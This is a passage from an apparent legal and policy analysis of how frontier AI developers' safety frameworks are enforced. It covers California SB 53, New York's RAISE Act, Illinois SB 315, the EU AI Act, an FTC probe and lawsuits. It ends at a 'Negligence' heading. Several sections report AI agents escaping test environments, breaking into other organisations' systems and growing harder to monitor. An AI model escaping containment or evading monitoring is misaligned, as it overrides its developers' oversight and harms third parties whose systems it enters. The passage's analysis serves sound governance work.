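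Supporters of this approach mainly argue that company insiders can see more than government inspectors. At one Australian drug plant, the parent company's inspectors came unannounced twice a year, usually in teams of three and for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. In another case, a medical director suspected a scientist of running 10 trials of a drug and inventing the other 90. He could quietly check how many animals and how much of the drug had been taken from stock. An AI developer's staff could make similar checks, such as comparing a reported test with records of computing time.

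Rules that firms write for themselves can carry serious penalties. In the United States, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence for failing to follow the company's government-approved plan for supporting a mine roof, after a collapse killed a miner. Regulators don't always approve such plans in advance. Ayres and Braithwaite describe American oil-spill rules under which companies wrote prevention plans and an engineer certified them, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred. A company that departed from its plan still risked a penalty of $5,000 a day. A law that uses a developer's threshold without requiring government approval of it is closer to the oil-spill rules than to the mining one.

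In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) specify when a government should rely on firms' plans. A government can prescribe equipment or methods, which works if firms operate alike and their technology changes slowly. It can also limit the harm that firms cause, which works if inspectors can measure the harm cheaply. If neither condition holds, the best option may be to make firms analyse their own hazards and plan for them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Food safety is one of their examples, because processing plants differ widely and some meat has to ship before laboratory results on contamination come back.

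Frontier AI poses much the same difficulties. The worst harms would be rare, so an inspector can't count them and set a limit. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, but their methods change so quickly that an official list of approved techniques would soon be obsolete.

### Do the premises hold for frontier AI?

This approach works only if the company knows more than the state, the company's interests overlap with the public's, and the regulator can tell a good plan from a bad one.

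The company knows more than the state about its tests, its computing budget and what its staff use the model for, but it doesn't necessarily know whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic judged that the models it had in mid-July 2026 were below its threshold, while METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. A critic could say that the company therefore has no special knowledge of the one fact that matters, but the company can investigate that fact much more easily than the state can, because it holds the model and the logs. This is a good reason to let the company run the first test, but not to treat its conclusion as final.

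Mandatory reporting could also make a company's internal discussions less honest. If writing "we can't rule this out" in a memo starts a legal duty, staff will learn to write something else. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem when it required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality units. The industry argued that the units would be less frank if officials could read their findings, and the FDA agreed not to ask for them in routine inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a compromise: routine reports stay private, but the regulator hears about any violation that management refuses to correct. For AI, a test score is a safer trigger than the wording of a memo because staff can't soften it by rephrasing.

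Companies' interests only partly overlap with the public's. Both want to prevent the theft of a model's weights, but a delay in research that may benefit the public could make the company lose its lead. Coglianese and Lazer show how enforcement can discourage a firm from voluntarily investigating its own operations. Suppose an investigation has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. Its expected value is $100,000, so the firm will investigate if doing so costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance of uncovering a problem that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected value falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, and the firm is better off not investigating.

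A law that attaches duties to voluntary capability tests would create the same incentive, apart from any temptation to set thresholds high. The remedy is to make the testing compulsory too. If the investigation costs $50,000, the firm expects to lose $150,000 by carrying it out. It will do so only if it expects to lose more by refusing, so if the regulator catches one refusal in ten, the fine has to exceed $1.5 million. A frontier developer could have far more at stake than this invented firm, so a fine that looks large to legislators may not be enough.

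Food safety also shows that regulators may struggle to judge companies' plans. After the United States required food processors to write hazard plans, the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, including 42 that hadn't fully analysed their hazards. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought that reviewing all their plants' plans could take up to five more years. Yet tests before and after the change showed that salmonella became roughly 10 to 60% less common, depending on the product. The data were limited, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, but they suggest that plans can do some good even when poorly supervised.

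An AI office would have far fewer companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a small expert team could read every framework before it took effect. However, they also say the government is short of technical expertise, and the office would have to compete with the developers to hire that team. The office would also get little feedback. Food inspectors can count salmonella to find out whether plans are working, but an AI office might see no catastrophes for years whether the frameworks were good or bad.

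One advantage that Ayres and Braithwaite claim for company-written rules may not apply to AI. They argue that rules should differ between firms, because a uniform pollution limit can be so costly for older factories that some prefer to break it. A very clean factory can partly make up for a dirty one, but strong security at one AI developer does not protect the weights at another, and a single theft could be enough to cause a disaster. Companies can use different safeguards, but there is less reason to let the level of protection differ.

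### A warning system modelled on bank regulation

The proposals so far deal with one company at a time. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adds a way to watch for risks building up across several developers. It borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, which make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The proposed system covers models that developers use internally, so it could apply to automated research before any public release.

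One layer of the system handles warnings. Developers' test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators send reports to a central coordinator, which ranks them by severity and passes them to expert groups that have already prepared response plans. In the American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would evaluate them. The coordinator could notice patterns that no single developer could see, such as several developers crossing a dangerous-capability threshold within the same period.

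The other layer sets safety "buffers", which are restrictions that tighten as risk rises. Mehta scores each model on three measures:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** is training computation × autonomy × reach, with autonomy and reach each scored from 0 to 1. It estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do.
- **Cumulative red-team hours** are the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model fail. An hour counts for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access to the model.
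- **The alignment robustness score** measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which give a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10^25, below the top tier's starting point of 5 × 10^25. But the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the coordinator uses the upper ends of the estimates, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the compute-at-risk to about 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the agent in the top tier. A developer that reveals less therefore faces tighter restrictions, which partly addresses the problem of silence.

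The agent has had 1,680 hours of testing, but after the discounts only 588 count towards the 1,000 that its tier requires. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer must arrange more independent testing and stop the agent from changing the company's production software until an independent audit. It also can't give the agent more users or tools. By Mehta's weights, a national AI safety institute would need 412 hours to make up the shortfall in testing if it had full access to the model's internals, but 1,030 hours if it could only send the model queries through a high-volume connection.

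Under Mehta's proposal, restrictions normally follow trends over weeks or months, so that a developer gains little by timing one test or release. But restrictions can tighten at once if a model crosses a threshold declared in advance. A company's own threshold could serve as that threshold, although Mehta doesn't say whether the developer or the government would declare it. He leaves the connection with companies' frameworks for later work.

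Mehta's proposal also lacks much of what a statute would need. It sets no deadline for reports and no formula for turning the three scores into particular restrictions. Its numerical limits are illustrations, to be replaced after a trial. The trial would be voluntary, because neither the export-control bureau nor CAISI has the power to demand such reports. Mehta leaves developers that refuse to cooperate outside the scope of the paper. He acknowledges the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance if the estimates behind them are poor.

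The reach measure is especially poorly suited to automated research. It reflects the share of other systems and users that a model can affect, so an agent that works only on its own successor scores low, even though it could shape everything the successor does. Mehta proposes a minimum reach score for highly capable models but doesn't give its value. The reporting categories cover misuse, loss of control, security breaches and failures of alignment but don't mention the automation of AI research, so Larch's score of 23 wouldn't clearly belong in any of them.

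## Which laws already hold developers to their own frameworks?

California already penalises large AI developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. New York will do so from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 1 January 2028. All three states let developers decide almost entirely for themselves what makes a framework adequate. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop the most capable models, and a company can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice that requires it to write a framework. The EU comes closer to setting a standard for adequate frameworks, but the European Commission has not yet used it against any company.

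### California's SB 53

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) fall on "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework, so a laboratory that raised billions from investors, sold nothing and used its model only to automate its own research would not need one, however capable the model was.

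The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the results, and the adequacy of the safeguards, when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
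- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

A covered developer's framework must include thresholds, which three of the twelve frameworks counted in December 2025 lacked. But the developer decides where to set them and what to do when a model reaches one.

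"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Automated AI R&D is not on the list, so a developer would have to set a threshold for it only if it were a route to one of the listed harms, most plausibly loss of control.

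The developer must then "implement" and "comply with" what it has published, and failing to do so is itself a violation. Suppose a framework allows only 50 employees to access a dangerous model's weights, and the company lets 60 copy them. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty even if nobody steals the weights.

The duty adds more when a company has written its promises firmly. Anthropic describes most of its safeguards at the automated R&D threshold as plans, and a court may be reluctant to treat an abandoned plan as a violation. There could also be a dispute about which document is binding. OpenAI, for instance, has both its Preparedness Framework and its newer Frontier Governance Framework. A developer with two frameworks could argue that a promise found only in the older one isn't part of the framework it published under SB 53.

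**False statements.** No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If a safety chief announces that a model has passed every test in the framework without checking whether anyone ran the tests, she may believe what she says, but the exemption doesn't apply because her statement isn't reasonable.

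California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

This duty matters most for automated research, because it covers models that no customer has seen. But summaries are due on a schedule, not when a model crosses the company's threshold. A developer whose model crossed its automated R&D threshold the day after it filed a summary could wait three months to report it. At the pace described in OpenAI's Critical level, AI would deliver about three generations of improvement in that time. SB 53 gives California's office only confidential notice, the first level of government response, and no power to send examiners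 or order safeguards.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reaching a capability threshold does not count as an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the break-in alone would therefore probably not qualify. It might qualify if the agent had also deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

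**Penalties.** Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The legislature didn't define how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that ignores a safeguard for 90 days has committed one violation or 90. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, even though smaller ones must also follow the rules on incidents and false statements.

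No official routinely checks whether a developer follows its framework, so the Attorney General depends largely on what companies publish and on employees who speak up. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

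### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law began as a stricter bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a test of adequacy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement that omits the prohibition and closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

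The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of a large developer and of catastrophic risk, and the same ten headings for the framework. It also includes the same duty to comply with the framework and the same rule on false statements. From 1 January 2027, it applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A company that already follows its framework in California will have little to rewrite, but it will face several new demands:

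- **Detail.** The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter. California asks only how the developer "approaches" it.
- **Speed.** Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has, whichever comes first. A company therefore can't put off the report by refusing to reach a conclusion.
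- **A dedicated office.** A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the Act. It can consider requiring further disclosures, including copies of the frameworks themselves. The office must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months, and may pass the summaries to other government bodies.
- **Registration.** A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contact people. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The office can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.
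- **Higher penalties.** The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The rule-making power could become the most important of these, because the office can ask for more information without waiting for the legislature. It could, for instance, try to require notice when a model crosses a company's own threshold, a duty that none of the three state laws imposes. It would have a much weaker case for setting a minimum threshold or level of security, because the Act refers to rules that implement its provisions, none of which sets a minimum, and to additional reporting or publication.

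### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework, comply with it and commission an audit. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before it needs an auditor.

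Apart from the audit, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely repeats the other two laws. It has the ten headings, quarterly internal-use summaries, and New York's penalties and 72-hour deadline. Failing to commission an audit is also a violation.

Each year the developer must hire a third-party auditor with demonstrated competence, including access to people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and the Act doesn't require developers to change auditors.

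The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations and the developer's reasons for them. The report also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the permitted grounds.

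The audit fills the biggest gap in California's law, where finding a violation depends on a whistleblower or a careless public statement. An auditor can compare the framework's commitments on access to model weights with the company's access records. However, the Act requires the auditor to check only whether the company meets the legal requirements, and those don't include having a good framework. The auditor's recommendations are also meant to improve compliance. An auditor who thought a threshold was absurdly high could mention it, but wouldn't have to, and could still certify that the company had complied.

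Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk that could spread across the EU. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Under Article 55, it must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply whatever the developer has promised in its own framework.

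The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects companies that don't sign to comply in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

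A signatory's framework must define risk tiers and acceptance criteria. A risk tier is much like a capability threshold because it must be measurable and based on what the model can do. For cyber offence, METR suggests in a template that an unacceptable tier be defined by how sophisticated an attack the model can carry out autonomously. The acceptance criteria determine whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must set it in advance, so that they can't loosen it when a product is ready to launch. They should release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable.

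The company runs lighter evaluations during development and a full assessment just before release. In that assessment, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the company compares each risk with its tiers and estimates how far its safeguards reduce that risk. It then adds a safety margin for gaps in the tests and for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards, and compares the result with its acceptance criteria.

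Before putting the model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that covers how it identified and analysed the risks. It must also assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are concerns about whether the framework is adequate or the company is following it, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A company would find it harder to rely on a weak framework under the European regime than under any of the American ones. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. The AI Office can therefore compare one company's safeguards with the best its competitors use. The standard is still loose,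 because "often" leaves room for exceptions and the state of the art will be poor if the whole industry protects its models badly.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a hypothetical company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion. California would have to fine it for 1,500 violations, at $1 million each, to reach the same sum. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

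So far the Commission has asked developers for information. On 24 August its AI Office sent the first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said the requests covered safety measures, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. The companies replied, and on 9 November she said the office was still analysing the answers.

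Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

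Virkkunen's reasons for asking again show the limits of relying on companies' reports. She told reporters that the two companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. In October, some outlets had already called the requests an investigation, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted then that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. By early December, there was no sign of change.

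If the Commission goes further, it may first have to establish that the AI Act applies. Some legal experts argue that the Act covers models on the market and not those still in testing. A Commission official answered that it won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

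That dispute matters a great deal for automated research. On the official's reading, the Act could cover a model that escapes a company's systems, but it may not cover one that designs its successor inside the company, because that model has neither escaped nor gone on sale. The American laws explicitly cover internal use, though they are weaker in almost every other respect.

In November several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on the Commission to go beyond requests and use "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they also urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about, for example, their computing use and test results.

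### The four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Must a framework exist? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for signatories; others must show compliance another way |
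| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a commitment under the Code |
| Must it be adequate? | No minimum standard | No minimum standard, but more detail | No minimum standard | Partly: the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk, but they choose their acceptance criteria |
| Who checks? | Attorney General, helped by whistleblowers | Attorney General and a new state office | Annual independent auditor, then Attorney General | AI Office |
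| Maximum sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; restrictions on the model |

None of the four laws requires a company to notify the government when it reaches its own automated R&D threshold. The American laws require developers to follow frameworks that include their thresholds, while the EU's notification duties depend on computation, release and incidents.

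### A weak framework, followed perfectly

Suppose Sorrel, an invented developer large enough for all four laws to apply, publishes a framework with something under each of the ten headings. Its threshold for automated AI R&D is a model that can replace the entire research staff at a tenth of the cost. Two employees test for this once a year. If a model reaches the threshold, Sorrel will review its access logs every month. Sorrel's newest model already does most of the company's research and has doubled the pace of progress. 2,000 employees can copy its weights. Sorrel runs its annual test, correctly finds the model below the threshold and files every report on time.

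In **California**, Sorrel has probably broken no law, because it has written, published and complied with a framework. The Attorney General could argue that such a thin document doesn't describe how Sorrel manages catastrophic risk, but the legal term "approaches" is easy to satisfy. The case would be stronger if Sorrel's chief executive announced that theft of the weights was practically impossible. The Attorney General could then argue that the claim was misleading and that nobody who knew about the 2,000 employees could reasonably have believed it. The chief executive could, however, truthfully say that Sorrel follows its framework.

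In **New York**, the state would have a slightly stronger argument because the law requires detail, and the new office could ask to see more. The state would still struggle to make Sorrel lower the threshold or cut the number of people with access. In **Illinois**, an auditor would examine the company and could properly report that it had substantially complied. The report might embarrass Sorrel if it described the access arrangements, but it wouldn't put the company in breach.

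In the **EU**, the result depends on whether Sorrel sells the model. If it does, the AI Office will have a Model Report to examine and can compare Sorrel's security with other developers'. It could conclude that Sorrel hasn't done enough to reduce systemic risk, even though Sorrel kept every promise in its framework. That failure would breach the AI Act itself, and the Commission could fine Sorrel or restrict the model. If Sorrel uses the model only for its own research, the Commission may have no case until the model escapes or goes on sale.

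A rival of Sorrel's might have a much stricter framework that allows only 50 people to copy the weights. If it let a fifty-first person copy them for a week, the rival would have broken California law and Sorrel would not, even though the rival's model would be far safer from theft.

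## How could a safety promise be enforced where no AI statute covers it?

In the United States, an AI company that breaks its published safety framework may also break general laws on deception, securities, contracts or negligence, or a commitment it has made to a state attorney general. Ayobami (2025) therefore goes too far, at least for the United States, in arguing in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that nothing compels companies to follow the frameworks they publish. But lawmakers and judges developed these rules with other products in mind, and each rule is a poor fit for safety frameworks in some respect.

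Suppose a developer called Alder promises in its framework to reach RAND's SL4 security level before it deploys any model above its hacking threshold. Alder's annual revenue is $300 million, which is too low for SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois to require it to follow its own framework, and it sells nothing in Europe. On 1 March it launches a model above the threshold and announces that the model meets every requirement of the framework. Only the executives know that the security work is four months behind. In April Alder sells shares to investors. In June criminals steal the model's weights and use them to attack a hospital group, which loses $40 million.

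| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can sue | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | Orders to change conduct; refunds and penalties in some cases |
| Securities fraud | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, made knowingly or recklessly, on which they relied and which caused their loss | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which need not prove reliance or loss | Damages; SEC penalties |
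| Contract | A binding promise, a breach and a resulting loss | The other party, which may be a government agency | Damages; ending the contract |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure | Whoever suffered the harm | Damages |
| Undertaking to a state | A signed commitment and a breach of it | The attorney general who obtained it | A court order to comply |

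### Deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone.

Alder's framework is harder to call a lie because it is a promise about the future. In an ordinary fraud case, a broken promise is fraud only if the company never meant to keep it, and Alder may have intended to reach SL4 when it wrote the framework. The FTC has been stricter about privacy policies, which it treats as claims about how a company handles data that become misleading once the company does something else. The launch announcement is easier to challenge because it described the present and was false on the day Alder published it.

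The FTC's case is weakest on whether the claim mattered to customers. The FTC usually presumes that express claims do, but Alder could answer that people who use its chatbot to draft emails don't choose it for the security of its weights. In the privacy cases, the data at risk belonged to the customers, whereas most victims of a model theft are not customers. The FTC would have a better case if it could find a bank or hospital that had asked about the framework before buying.

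For a first offence under Section 5, the FTC can usually order a company to change its conduct but can't fine it. Breaking such an order costs more than $50,000 per violation. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An order against Alder could make its SL4 promise binding in the same way, though only for later models.

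### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating the safety of AI systems, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The FTC had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

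On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand for information more than 50 pages long. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because a deception case needs a public claim to compare with what the company did.

The FTC then demanded on 26 October that Anthropic executives testify, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation also includes METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse their incidents. As of early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

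The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that companies are responsible for harm done by their chatbots, and that logs showed the systems had followed instructions rather than acted on their own. If the FTC holds to that view, a company will find it hard to avoid blame by saying its model acted on its own. Infobae also reports that Ferguson co-chairs a presidential task force that has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

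### State consumer law

States have their own laws against deceptive practices, and many can seek penalties for a first offence. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first case a state has brought over the cyberattacks. The suit is also the closest real counterpart to a case against Alder.

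The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. This argument depends on the public assurances, because customers can't be misled by a policy they haven't seen. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

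The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, a claim that someone's conduct harms a whole community. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. The public nuisance claim doesn't require the state to show that OpenAI broke a promise; the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

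The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If 200,000 customers saw Alder's launch announcement and a court counted each customer as a separate violation, the maximum would be 200,000 × $2,500 = $500 million, though the court could set a much lower figure.

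Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users. They accuse the company of misleading the public about the chatbot's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). One demand concerns automated AI R&D. The states want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). That would be an ambitious remedy for a consumer-protection case, because a judge who finds that a company misled people about a chatbot can easily order it to correct the claim but will need a stronger reason to control its research.

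Private groups are trying a similar route. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court in November for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging. This argument may be the nonprofits' best chance of getting past the first hearing.

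### Securities fraud

Investors who bought Alder's shares in April have a clearer complaint than its chatbot users, because a false claim about security could affect the value of the whole company. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, the investors would have to prove that Alder's executives knew the launch announcement was false or were reckless about it, and here the executives knew. The rule covers both private and public share sales, so it applies to OpenAI's fundraising as well as to Anthropic's planned stock-market listing.

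A company that lists its shares faces a stricter rule. Investors who buy shares under a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that public companies often have for cautious forecasts doesn't extend to an initial public offering. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the FTC's investigation could be costly and force it to change the design of its models. Such warnings help a company only if they are accurate. If Alder told investors that it "might" fail to meet its framework when it had already failed, the warning could be misleading.

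But courts often treat broad statements of principle as aspirations that no sensible investor would rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded investors when its chief executive broke the company's ethics code. A lawsuit based on "We put safety first" would probably fail in the same way. A promise to reach SL4 before deployment is much more specific, and Alder's claim to have met it is more specific still.

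Investors must also show that the false statement cost them money. Shipping early might have raised Alder's share price, and investors would lose money only when the truth came out. For example, Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors its mines were safe. Its shares fell after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, and investors sued and settled for $265 million. Securities law can therefore deter a company from breaking a safety promise, but investors usually sue only after a disaster has revealed the breach.

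### Contracts and government procurement

A framework on a company's website is rarely a contract, because customers usually give nothing in return for it and many never read it. Northwest Airlines defeated a contract claim over its privacy policy in 2004, partly because the passengers hadn't claimed to have read the policy. Alder's terms of service probably also limit its liability.

A large customer can avoid these problems by writing the framework into its contract with Alder. The clause could require Alder to meet the version in force at signing, report any departure within three days and let the customer inspect the evidence. The customer could then end the contract in March without waiting for a theft. The hospital group in the example has no such rights, because it never bought anything from Alder.

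When the federal government is the customer, it can also sue under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly submits false claims for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Since 2021 the Justice Department has made a point of using this law against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

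Suppose a federal agency had made SL4 a condition of payment and Alder had sent it three monthly invoices of $1 million, each certifying compliance. If a court treated the whole $3 million as the government's loss, Alder would owe three times that, $9 million, before penalties. But if officials knew about the missing security and kept paying, Alder would have strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter to them, which could ruin the case. The contract route is therefore most useful when the government is willing to stop using a model it wants.

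### Negligence

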